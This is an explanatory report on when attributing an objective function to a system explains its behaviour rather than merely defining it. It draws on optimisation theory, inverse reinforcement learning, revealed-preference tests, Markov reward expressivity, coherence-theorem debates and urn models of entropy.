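# What it means to call something an optimisation process: objective functions as explanations and as definitions

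## What an objective function is, and the two uses made of it

An objective function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, with either higher or lower scores counting as better, depending on the convention. It is also called a target function (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Objective function*). An engineer who wants a cheap delivery route writes down the cost of each route and then looks for the cheapest. Scientists often work in the other direction, watching an animal, a market or a computer program and then supplying the function that it seems to maximise. In *The quest for optimality*, Schoemaker (1991) traced this practice in economics (people maximise utility), physics (least effort), chemistry (entropy) and biology (survival of the fittest). He also warned, using economics as his example, that ideas of optimality are flexible enough to invite rationalisation after the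 event.

Even when the engineer and the scientist write the same formula, only the scientist's function can be wrong about the world, because the scientist guessed it and the engineer chose it.

### Problems, algorithms and processes

Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* describes an optimisation problem as having a variable to choose, an objective function of that variable, and constraints that rule out some choices. The solution is the allowed choice that gives the best value of the objective function. The book writes the problem as minimisation, but this also covers maximisation, because maximising a function is the same as minimising its negative.

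Suppose a farmer has 40 metres of fencing and wants a rectangular pen with the largest possible area. A pen that is w metres wide is 20 − w metres long, so the objective function is the area, w(20 − w). The fencing comes in whole metres, and a track beside the site limits the width to 8 metres. The options are therefore the widths from 1 to 8 metres, which score 19, 36, 51, 64, 75, 84, 91 and 96 square metres. The solution is a width of 8 metres. Without the track, the solution would be a 10-by-10 square with an area of 100 square metres, but the objective function would be the same.

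An algorithm is a procedure for finding the solution. The farmer could work out all eight areas and pick the largest. Or he could start at some width, such as 3 metres, compare it with the widths on either side, move to the better one and repeat until neither side is better. Here that takes him to 8 metres. But if a bog took 30 square metres of usable ground from the 5-metre pen alone, the score at 5 would drop from 75 to 45, and the farmer would stop at 4, with a score of 64, because 5 scores lower. Boyd and Vandenberghe call methods of this kind local, and note that they give no information about how far the result falls short of the best.

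"Optimisation process" is a looser term. It covers any process in the world that people describe as pushing outcomes towards higher scores on some measure, whether or not anyone has written that measure down. *The ground of optimization* opens with the question of how a computer program solving an optimisation problem relates to a team of people building a house. The builders have no formula or list of options, and nobody expects them to build the best possible house.

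In *Optimization* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure the strength of an optimisation process from its results. He ranks all the possible outcomes by the preferences the process seems to have, then finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that came about. This fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. The base-2 logarithm of its inverse gives the strength in bits. For the pen, a width of 8 is the best of eight options, so it scores 3 bits. A width of 7 is second best, so the fraction is 2 in 8 and the score is 2 bits. A width of 1 scores 0. In Yudkowsky's illustration, twenty bits is enough to hit a target that is one in a million. The outcome need not be the best one available. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which is not the best car its atoms could make but beats the overwhelming majority of arrangements of those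 atoms, since nearly all of them are not cars.

However, the measure requires a ranking of the outcomes. A pen 1 metre wide and 19 metres long scores 0 bits if the aim is a large area. If the aim is a sheep race, the narrow passage down which farmers drive sheep in single file, the same pen is the best of the eight options and scores the full 3 bits. A stranger who finds the fence in a field has to decide which objective function to attribute to it, and can't do so by counting outcomes.

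### A definition or a hypothesis

People use an objective function as either a definition or an explanation. In the definitional use, they stipulate the function or derive it from the same behaviour it describes, so no observation could count against it. In the explanatory use, the function is a hypothesis that they form from some observations and use to predict what the system would do in other situations.

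When a thermostat's designer says "its objective is 20 degrees", the statement is a stipulation, since 20 degrees is the setting. If the room then stays at 16 degrees all winter, people conclude that the thermostat is faulty or the heater is too small, not that the designer was mistaken about the objective. The stipulated objective is useful because it gives them something to judge the device against.

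A visitor who has never seen the manual can use the same sentence as a forecast. Suppose she has watched the room stay close to 20 degrees through a week of mild, even weather. A heater with no thermostat, burning fuel at a constant rate, could have produced the same readings. Then someone opens a window on a cold night. If the device regulates the room to 20 degrees, the heater should burn more fuel as the room cools, and should run at full power if it is too weak to make up the loss. If it only burns at a constant rate, the room will get colder and the heater will keep burning at that rate. The visitor's hypothesis gives her a prediction she could not have got from the week's readings, because they included no open window.

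If the thermostat breaks and always outputs 20, whatever the room's temperature, an observer can still say that its objective is to output 20. He can define a function that gives 1 for "20" and 0 for anything else, and the device will score 1 every time. But this only restates that the device always outputs 20. Someone who had just kept a list of its outputs would make the same prediction about tomorrow, for the same reason. The observer would add content to the label by claiming, for instance, that the device would return to 20 after someone forced the output to 19. That would be a real hypothesis about how the broken thermostat behaves, though most likely a false one.

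One use can also lead to the other. Someone who knows the designer's setting has good reason to forecast that the room will return to 20 degrees. But the forecast also assumes that the device works, which the designer's stipulation cannot establish.

### A dispute about markets

A discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, shows what happens when people mix the two uses. *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* [sic] had begun by 9 January 2011, the date under which one of its comments appears in the list of links beneath an older Yudkowsky essay, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*.

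The opening poster assumed that human intelligence and evolution are optimisation processes, and asked whether markets are another kind. One commenter thought that any mechanism that solves a problem and learns from the past would qualify. Another found the question strange, because people designed markets to optimise the distribution of resources. A third was impressed that the system as a whole produces highly nonrandom outcomes. One participant noticed that everybody was using a different test and suggested that they all stop using the phrase "optimisation process".

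Tim Tyler then claimed that the whole world is an optimisation process, including water flowing downhill. When asked what the water optimises, he answered entropy. A commenter called shadow objected that a process can consistently increase a variable without optimising it. A nation's GDP may grow year after year without the nation optimising its GDP, and the claim that the world economy optimises output is "just a candidate story, not fact". The objection rested on shadow's view that objective functions are definitions, not axioms, so nobody can take them as facts. In a proper optimisation problem, the function comes first and the solution follows from it, whereas Tyler had observed a phenomenon and then assigned a function to it.

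Shadow is right about GDP. If "the nation optimises GDP" means only that the figure has gone up every year, extending the trend line gives the same forecast. The general objection is weaker, because it confuses a function with a claim about who or what maximises it. Statisticians define GDP, and no observation can refute their definition. But the claim that a particular government would drop any policy that lowered GDP is about the government, and it could turn out to be false. Similarly, we can test whether this farmer chooses pens for their area, even though area itself is a matter of definition. Calling something a candidate story seems to concede this, since a candidate can be tested.

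One reply was that shadow had the wrong sense of the word in mind. On this view, the function an optimisation process maximises can be implicit in its structure or behaviour, without anyone having stated it. This is a fair account of how people on the forum used the term, but it does not answer the objection, because if behaviour alone is enough to determine the function, the broken thermostat has one too.

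Another participant agreed with shadow that water is not an optimiser but made a better case. This commenter argued that people do extract the function from the phenomenon, including in the two most respectable examples. Biologists arrive at fitness by counting surviving offspring, and economists infer a person's preferences from their choices, under the name of revealed preference. Fitness is not a tautology, because biologists use the fitness of earlier generations to predict that of the present one. The commenter conceded that, on shadow's view, those who explain choices by revealed preference are "merely explaining the consistency of behavior over time", so they explain less than they seem to. Still, the argument answers shadow's complaint about method, because an observer may build the function from observation as long as some observations remain that did not go into building it.

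The same commenter separately argued for leaving water out because it lacks retargetability. When the environment changes, natural selection goes in a new direction by the same mechanism, and a person trained to have different tastes will choose different things by the same reasoning. The commenter found it hard to imagine giving water a new "downhill", though iron balls rolling on a table might qualify if someone could move magnets underneath. Tyler replied that water can find the low points of any surface someone shapes, and that retargetability sounded like the commenter's own addition to the meaning of the word. They were partly disagreeing about whether the shape of the ground is part of the system. If it belongs to the water's surroundings, reshaping the ground retargets the water.

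Tyler and shadow were closer on one point than either seems to have noticed, since both held that optimisation implies much more than a steady increase. The second law of thermodynamics requires only that the entropy of a closed system not fall. Tyler said that a claim that some system maximises entropy constrains expectations much more than that. Whether such claims are true is a question for physics, but they are at least the right kind of claim, because they pick out one course of events from the many in which entropy rises.

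### What "explanatory" means

Throughout this report, attributing an objective function to something is explanatory when it lets someone work out something about unseen cases that they could not have got from a plain record of its behaviour. The record includes the obvious extrapolation that the same behaviour will continue. Unseen cases can come from old data, provided that nobody used those data to construct the function.

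Yudkowsky attached much the same condition to his measure. An observer who does not already know a mind's preferences should infer them from some of the evidence and then use them to make testable predictions. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *seq rerun aiming at the target*, described how this might go. Someone watches a process change a system from one state to another. The new state is better for a vast number of goals, and so far each could equally be the objective. The commenter's example was that gravity might be an optimisation process for collecting water in the basement. The process then acts on a second system, and the observer keeps only the goals that it advanced in both. After many systems, the remaining goals may form a narrow target. If the observer can now predict which way the process will take a new system, without knowing the mechanism, the commenter thought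 there were excellent grounds to call it an optimisation process for that target. The commenter offered this as a sufficient condition but suspected that it was not a necessary one.

To make an as-if attribution is to say that a system behaves as if it maximised a function, without saying anything about what happens inside it. Such an attribution can explain the system's behaviour even if the system contains no representation of its goal. Boyd and Vandenberghe list several examples: a person who maximises expected utility, an organism that maximises its reproductive success, a cell whose reaction rates maximise growth, and an electrical circuit whose currents minimise total power. They call all but the circuit "very crude models", but write that such models "often work very well".

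For the circuit, the model is exact. Suppose 3 amps reach a fork with a resistance of 1 ohm on one branch and 2 ohms on the other. Each branch uses power equal to the square of its current times its resistance. With 2 amps through the first branch and 1 through the second, the total is 4 + 2 = 6 watts. Every other way of dividing the 3 amps uses more; an even split uses 6.75. The current does divide 2 to 1. If a 1-ohm resistor replaces the 2-ohm one, the same rule gives an even split, which nobody could have inferred from measurements of the first circuit alone. So attributing an objective function to the circuit is explanatory, although no one supposes that the current has an aim, and although Ohm's law gives the same answers without reference to a minimum.

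Attributing an objective to a system can be explanatory in the sense used here even if the objective predicts no better than a rival description and nothing in the system computes it. Some readers will feel that a rule like this predicts the currents without explaining them, because they expect an explanation to meet one of those conditions. Schoemaker did list confusing prediction with explanation among the dangers of reasoning from optimality.

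## Why some objective function always fits, and what makes the claim testable

An observer can always build an objective function that fits a piece of behaviour. Suppose a woman drinks tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday and tea on Wednesday. There are eight possible sequences of tea and coffee over three mornings. If the observer scores her sequence as 1 and the other seven as 0, her behaviour is optimal. It would have been optimal whatever she drank, because the observer would have given the 1 to a different sequence. On Yudkowsky's measure, she would score the full 3 bits in every case.

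Other functions fit the same three mornings. One gives her a point whenever she drinks something different from the day before. If only Tuesday was warm, another function that fits gives her a point for tea on a cold morning and for coffee on a warm one. On a cold Thursday, she will drink coffee if she is alternating and tea if she is choosing by the weather. The function that scores the exact sequence covers only three mornings, so it gives no reason to expect either drink. On Thursday evening the observer can add whatever she drank, and it will fit again.

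In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that people can understand any system with outputs "as if" it were pursuing a goal, a phrase they credit to the economist Milton Friedman. Their examples include the broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees and a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. They conclude that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point, and that the choice of reference point is arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because an observer can choose alternation or the weather as the tea drinker's objective, but that choice doesn't determine what she drinks on Thursday. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing between descriptions.

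### Self-interest and purpose by definition

People make the same move in ordinary language when they argue that everyone is selfish. A nurse who works unpaid through the night must have wanted to, the argument goes, so she was serving her own interests. Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) criticises this reasoning in economics. If an economist defines a person's preferences as whatever the person chooses, and the person's utility as a number that is higher for whatever the person prefers, then egoists and altruists alike maximise their own utility. Sen called this an "enchanted world of definitions". The definitions exclude only inconsistent behaviour, such as choosing x over y one day and y over x the next. Critics of evolutionary theory have made a parallel complaint about "survival of the fittest".

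Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second boy replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

The second boy would be right if choices defined interests, but the first may have wanted the large apple and been ready to take the small one out of good manners. Sen called this motive commitment, meaning that a person acts on a principle even though it reduces their own welfare. He contrasted it with sympathy, where another person's good fortune makes one feel better off. Either motive can lead a boy to take the small apple, so an observer can't tell from the choice alone which one he has. To test the claim that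 the boy acts in his own interest, the observer needs evidence about his welfare that doesn't come from the choice itself.

The management theorist Stafford Beer read organisations in a similar way. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he used the slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. In one of his examples, a car company moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car broke down in new ways before his garage could mend it. The company may have been trying to tie up as little money as possible in parts, but to Beer, as a customer, it was a system for not supplying them. He admitted that such examples may be absurd but thought they supported the idea that observers attribute purposes to systems. On this modest reading, the slogan is a rule for using the word "purpose",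 and no observation could count against it.

Some people who repeat the slogan make a stronger claim. *Systems* (2024) recommends assuming at the start that a system's outputs are precisely what its designers intended. That is a claim about the designers, and it can be false. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the slogan on these grounds in April 2025. *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (2025) quotes his complaint that nobody uses it to prove obvious claims, such as that the purpose of airlines is to transport people. People use it for surprising claims, such as that the police must exist to tolerate crime because they do a bad job of solving it.

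Alexander also discusses the claim that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients. He answers that the hospital tries to cure as many as possible, but cancer is hard to cure. Someone would make the same mistake if they overlooked the track and concluded from the 8-metre pen that the farmer likes 8 metres.

Many readers defended the slogan. Their most popular argument, which Alexander reported in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the slogan's initials), was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether people care more about some hidden purpose at which it is succeeding. He agreed that this was worth considering, but objected that the slogan presents it as the only possible explanation. A reply to his essay, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, argues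 that inferring purposes from behaviour is often a useful heuristic.

These defences are reasonable, but they treat the slogan as a source of hypotheses that still need testing. Suppose a better cancer drug becomes available. If the hospital's staff are trying to cure as many patients as they can, they will adopt it and the cure rate will rise. If they are aiming to cure only two-thirds, they will turn it down or let standards slip elsewhere. Similarly, if a police force exists to tolerate crime, we should expect its officers to ignore a cheap new way of solving burglaries.

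### Working back from behaviour to reward

Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called the reward after each action and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour and tries to work out the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They found that the set is large, a problem they called degeneracy.

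Consider a mouse in a maze with three rooms, A, B and C, each connected to the other two. The mouse gets a reward of a, b or c for each minute it spends in the corresponding room, and each minute counts for γ times as much as the minute before, where γ is a little less than 1. Wherever the mouse starts, it goes to C and stays there. Staying in C is worth c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ). A minute in A followed by a move to C is worth a + γc/(1 − γ). Ng and Russell's theorem implies that the mouse's policy is optimal only if the first amount is at least as large as the second. The difference between them is c − a, so c must be at least as large as a. By the same calculation, c must be at least as large as b. Any rewards that meet these two conditions fit the behaviour.

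Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three rooms meet the conditions, and so do 1, 0 and 2. Rewards of 0, 0 and 0 also meet them, and would have met them whatever the mouse did, because every policy is optimal when every room has the same reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no series of experiments can rule out a constant reward. But a constant reward is useless for predicting where the mouse will go, because it gives an observer no reason to expect the mouse in C rather than A.

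Amin and Singh regard some of the remaining ambiguity as superficial. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two lists differ only in their units and starting point. The rest of the ambiguity comes from a shortage of evidence. If an experimenter closes off room C and the mouse settles in A, then a is at least as large as b. To find out how much better A is than B, the experimenter could let the mouse choose between A and a chute that leads to B or C at random. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can arrange any such transitions can recover any non-constant reward function, apart from its units and starting point, in a small number of experiments.

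Other researchers add assumptions about the agent until only one reward function fits the data, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes as a common response. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume an agent that gains something from acting unpredictably as well as from the reward. Such an agent takes better actions more often but does not always take the best one, so how often it takes each action gives some information about the size of the rewards. An observer can then recover the reward function up to a constant by watching the agent under two different values of γ, or in environments that differ enough.

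All these methods assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They divided an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. A rational planner picks the actions that bring the most reward, and an anti-rational planner picks the ones that bring the least. If we reverse the sign of every reward and replace the rational planner with the anti-rational one, the behaviour stays the same. Suppose the tea drinker gets +1 from tea on a cold morning and −1 from coffee, and picks the better drink, tea. If she instead gets −1 from tea and +1 from coffee but always picks the worse drink, she still drinks tea, and the two accounts agree about every other choice she could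 face.

A preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the anti-rational account, however far-fetched it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. Reversing the rewards and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the two accounts are about equally simple. Some accounts that nobody would take seriously are also simple. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, much like the first function for the tea drinker. Another has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that accounts like these are among the simplest that fit.

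The proof depends on the choice of programming language, because someone could design a language in which any given account has a short program. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed a language that can express a few basic steps briefly, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number from a list. They also argued, but did not prove, that the account most people would accept is more complex than the silly ones. It would have to describe human biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

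An observer who only wants to predict what the tea drinker will order can still use either account, because the prediction depends on the planner and the reward function together. The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to act on the reward function alone. A helper who accepts the anti-rational account will bring her coffee on cold mornings, believing that she likes it best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise links the harm from ambiguity to how the reward function is used, since someone who wants only an optimal policy can use any reward function that has the same optimal policies as the true one.

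Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring the reward function itself requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Behaviour alone is not enough to establish these assumptions. People seem to share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Restrictions that behaviour can violate

An observer can make the claim testable by committing in advance to a limited class of functions, so that some possible behaviour fits none of them. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied a case of this in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). Engineers normally choose an objective function and derive the controller that minimises it. Kalman started from the controller and looked for objective functions that would make it optimal, considering only quadratic ones. In the simplest case, these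 are weighted sums of the squared deviation from the target and the squared control effort.

In a hypothetical machine, the deviation from a target, x, grows at a rate equal to x if nobody intervenes. A controller pushes back with strength kx, so the deviation changes at a rate of (1 − k)x, and the machine returns to its target if k is greater than 1. For such k, if the deviation starts at 1, the squared deviation adds up over time to 1/(2(k − 1)), and the controller's squared effort adds up to k² times as much.

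| Strength of push (k) | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A controller with k = 1.5 returns the machine to its target. But a controller with k = 2 produces less deviation and uses less effort, because it brings the machine back sooner. So k = 1.5 is not optimal for any weights on deviation and effort. A controller with k = 3 is optimal when deviation has three times the weight of effort. Kalman showed that, for linear systems with a single control, a stable controller is optimal for some cost in his class if and only if its "return difference" is at least one in absolute value at all frequencies. The return difference measures how much feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components.

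The claim can no longer be tested if the observer allows a slightly wider class of costs. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, added a term that multiplies the deviation by the control, and showed that every linear system whose control depends only on the present state is then optimal for some cost. In the example, the control u is −1.5x when k = 1.5. The cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero when the controller does exactly this and positive otherwise, so it only measures whether the controller does what it already does. Multiplied out, this cost contains the term 3ux, which Kalman's class excludes.

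Economists have a similar test for consumers. Suppose that bread costs 2 and cheese costs 1, and a buyer spends 9 on 4 loaves and 1 cheese. Later bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and she spends 9 on 1 loaf and 4 cheeses. Each time, she could have bought the other bundle for 6. On the first occasion, she could even have bought 2 loaves and 5 cheeses for 9, which is more of both goods than in her second bundle. If her utility always increases with the amount of each good, her first choice shows that she prefers the first bundle to the second. By the same reasoning, her second choice shows the opposite, so no increasing utility function fits both choices.

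The word "increasing" is essential because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles could have chosen anything, like the mouse with a constant reward. The function must also stay the same. An observer could save the claim that she maximises utility by letting her tastes change with the date or the prices, but if he can do this whenever he likes, he is back to scoring the exact sequence.

With these restrictions in place, even one purchase supports a prediction. The buyer first chose 4 loaves and 1 cheese when she had 9 to spend. If she has 9 to spend at the new prices, she could buy anywhere from 0 to 9 loaves. But if she bought 3 or fewer and spent the rest on cheese, she would be choosing a bundle she could have afforded the first time, even though she could still afford her original bundle, which now costs only 6. That would contradict her first choice, so the hypothesis predicts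 that she will buy more than 3 loaves, and it fails when she buys 1.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that some increasing utility function makes every purchase in a finite list optimal if and only if the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any other that would have cost no more at the time, and a strict preference if the other would have cost less. GARP requires that these preferences never form a loop containing a strict one, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z strictly to x.

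An equivalent test uses inequalities. For each purchase i, the observer looks for a utility level Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, the value of an extra unit of money. For every pair of purchases, these must satisfy Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (the cost of bundle j minus the cost of bundle i, both at the prices of purchase i). In the example, each bundle costs 3 less than the other at the prices when the other was bought, so the conditions are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Adding these gives 3λ₁ + 3λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

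The theorem also shows how little a successful fit can establish. If some increasing utility function fits the purchases, so does a concave one, which roughly means that the buyer values mixtures and that extra amounts matter less to her as she gets more. A finite list of purchases therefore can't refute concavity without also refuting utility maximisation. In some cases, a fit is guaranteed whatever the buyer chooses. If her income doubles every year while prices stay the same, and she spends it all, she can't violate GARP, because she could never have afforded a later year's bundle in an earlier year.

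For this reason, researchers compare their subjects' choices with random ones. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller asked 176 people to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other participant, and varied how much a token was worth to each of them, which changed the price of giving. Most subjects faced eight such budgets. Only 18 of the 176, about 10 per cent, violated GARP, whereas more than three-quarters of random choosers would have done so on the eight budgets. This is good evidence that most subjects had consistent preferences about giving, but not that they were selfish, and fewer than a quarter of them kept everything for themselves. Researchers who fit utility functions to the choices of language models need the same kind of comparison.

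Reinforcement learning usually restricts rewards to be Markov, which means they depend on the current state and action, and perhaps on the next state, but not on the earlier history. Suppose that every morning is the same state for the tea drinker. If one drink earns more reward than the other, the best policy is to have that drink every day. If tea and coffee earn the same, every policy is equally good. So no Markov reward makes alternating better than every other policy. But if the state includes what she drank yesterday, a Markov reward can do this by rewarding her for switching. Whether the restriction rules out a pattern of behaviour therefore depends on how the observer describes the state.

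*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent with a Markov reward. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. The paper proves that each type includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may go north, south, east or west but must never turn.

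A smaller example shows why. Suppose the tea drinker works at home and at the office on alternate days, and the task is to drink tea in exactly one of the two places. If tea at home and coffee at the office is an optimal policy, then tea must give at least as much reward as coffee at home. If coffee at home and tea at the office is also optimal, then coffee must give at least as much reward as tea at home. So the two drinks give the same reward at home, and by the same argument they give the same reward at the office. But then drinking tea in both places is also optimal, so the reward doesn't express the task.

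Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each condition, mostly in small environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. They could express fewer sets when the policies within each set differed more.

These limits rarely rule out a reward function for a single observed policy. A reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state, and 0 for any other, makes the policy optimal, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's construction. The one exception in the 2021 paper concerns a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that no Markov reward can rank one policy above another if they differ only in such a state. A more useful restriction is to require the same reward function to work in several environments. Abel and colleagues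 proved that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each environment separately, but no single function that works in all of them. An observer who claims that an agent has the same objective everywhere therefore risks being wrong in a way that he avoids by fitting a new function each time.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some writers think that a capable agent must maximise the expected value of some utility function, meaning its average value weighted by probability. Yudkowsky defended this view in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argued that an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function will do worse by its own standards. Someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original pizza and three pennies fewer. Similarly, suppose a hospital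 administrator pays £50,000 to save one life in one ward but refuses to pay £10,000 to save one in another. By moving the £50,000 to the second ward, she could save five lives and lose one. If she wants to save as many lives as possible, she needs to put the same price on a life in every ward.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) with the construction that opened this section. For any agent, even a robot that only twitches, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the universe in which the agent acts as it does, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximises expected utility. Shah concluded that we learn nothing about what an agent will do from the fact that it maximises some utility function. In particular, we can't infer that it will pursue goals in the way people fear from advanced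 AI without a further assumption about which utility functions are likely.

Shah's argument is correct about utility functions over whole histories, but Yudkowsky's examples work because they leave out most of the history. The pizza eater loses only if he cares about pizza and money but not the swapping itself. If he enjoys the swaps, they may be worth three pennies to him. So the claim that an agent maximises expected utility can turn out to be false once someone specifies a narrow set of outcomes, such as lives saved. The dispute is then whether an agent that doesn't fit the narrow claim must really lose something.

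In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems people usually cite prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility. They do not prove, he argued, that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available one. One of the axioms is completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.

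A traveller may have no preference between a holiday in Rome and a holiday in Oslo. If she were exactly indifferent, adding £10 to the Rome holiday would make her prefer it to Oslo. If it doesn't, even though she prefers Rome with £10 to Rome alone, her preferences are incomplete. She then seems open to exploitation, because she might swap Rome with £10 for Oslo and then Oslo for Rome, leaving her £10 worse off. Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up Rome with £10, she would refuse to swap Oslo for Rome alone, though she could accept that swap if she had started with Oslo.

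No utility function that scores only the holidays and the money can describe Thornley's traveller. If she is willing to give up Rome with £10 for Oslo, the function must score Oslo at least as high as Rome with £10, and therefore higher than Rome alone. A maximiser of that function would never give up Oslo for Rome, whatever she started with. Thornley's traveller sometimes would, so we could tell the two apart by offering them the same swap after different histories.

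## How a variable can keep rising without being optimised

A country's GDP can rise every year because its population is growing, whether or not anyone aims to raise it. Suppose that 10 million workers each produce goods and services worth £30,000 a year, and that the whole population, workers included, grows by 2 per cent a year. GDP will rise from £300 billion to £306 billion in the first year and double in about 35 years. If people's habits stay the same, the number of dental fillings and the weight of household rubbish will also grow by 2 per cent a year, for the same reason. The country isn't optimising for rubbish, even though rubbish rises as steadily as GDP, so a steady rise alone doesn't show that a variable is being optimised.

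A variable can also rise because most of the possible states have a higher value, because a boundary stops it from falling, or because it is a by-product of something else.

### Mixing by chance

In 1907 the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised a model of mixing that uses two urns and a number of balls. At each step, someone picks one of the balls at random, whichever urn it is in, and moves it to the other urn. The chance that an urn loses a ball is therefore the fraction of the balls it holds (*Irreversibility and randomness*, 2025).

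Suppose there are 100 balls and all of them start on the left. The first ball moved must come from the left, and the second comes from the left with probability 99/100. In general, when there are n balls on the left, that side loses one with probability n/100 and gains one with probability 1 − n/100, so the expected change is 1 − n/50. This is zero when n is 50, and when n is above 50 it removes 2 per cent of the excess over 50. The expected number on the left after t steps is therefore 50 + 50 × 0.98ᵗ, which is about 68 after 50 steps, 57 after 100 and 51 after 200. *Irreversibility and typicality* (2019) proves that when the number of balls is very large, each run stays close to this kind of average.

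The entropy also rises. In this model, the entropy of a count is the logarithm of the number of arrangements of the individual balls that give that count. Only one arrangement puts all 100 balls on the left, 100 arrangements put 99 there, and about 10²⁹ put 50 there. As *The role of the number of degrees of freedom and chaos* (2015) explains, an even split is the equilibrium because it has the most arrangements. About 96 per cent of all arrangements have between 40 and 60 balls on the left.

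Nothing in the procedure selects the mixed arrangements. If moving ball 37 turns one arrangement into another, moving it again reverses the change, and each move has a 1 in 100 chance. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) also notes that the model is reversible, and cites a proof by the mathematician Mark Kac that N balls which all start in one urn take 2ᴺ steps on average to return there. With 4 balls that is 16 steps, so an observer would soon see the mixing undo itself, but with 100 balls it is about 10³⁰ steps, far too many for anyone to see it happen. In *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, Tim Tyler similarly said of his flowing water that the microscopic laws of physics allow it to run uphill as readily as down, and that it runs down for statistical reasons.

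An observer who has only watched the left urn lose balls could use the claim that the urns maximise entropy to predict that a left urn with 20 balls will tend to gain them. But the urns are a very weak optimisation process on Yudkowsky's measure, which compares an outcome with a random pick, because after a long run their state is a random pick. *Nonequilibrium dynamics of urn models* describes the equilibrium as a binomial distribution, the same one that results from tossing a fair coin for each ball. A person who put all 100 balls back in the left urn because she wanted them there would score 100 bits on this measure.

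A small change to the rule also shows that the even split is not a goal. Suppose each ball on the left is twice as likely to be picked as each ball on the right. Moves in the two directions then balance when about 33 balls are on the left. If all the balls start on the left, the count falls past 50, where a process that optimised the mixture would stop. It continues towards 33, even though a count of 50 has over 300 times as many arrangements.

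This does not break the second law of thermodynamics, which concerns the total entropy of an isolated system. If balls leave the left urn more readily because it stands on a high shelf, they release heat as they fall, and the total must include the entropy of that heat. The maximum entropy production hypothesis goes further than the second law, claiming that climates and ecosystems produce entropy as fast as their circumstances allow.

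### Growth away from a boundary

Suppose 16 species of worm all start at size 1, the smallest size at which a worm can live. In each period, every species grows or shrinks by one size with equal probability, except that a species at size 1 stays there instead of shrinking. After four periods, the expected result is six species at size 1, four at size 2, four at size 3, and one each at sizes 4 and 5. The mean has risen from 1 to about 2.2, although being large brings no advantage. Species above size 1 are as likely to shrink as to grow, so all of the increase comes from species at size 1, which can grow but can't shrink.

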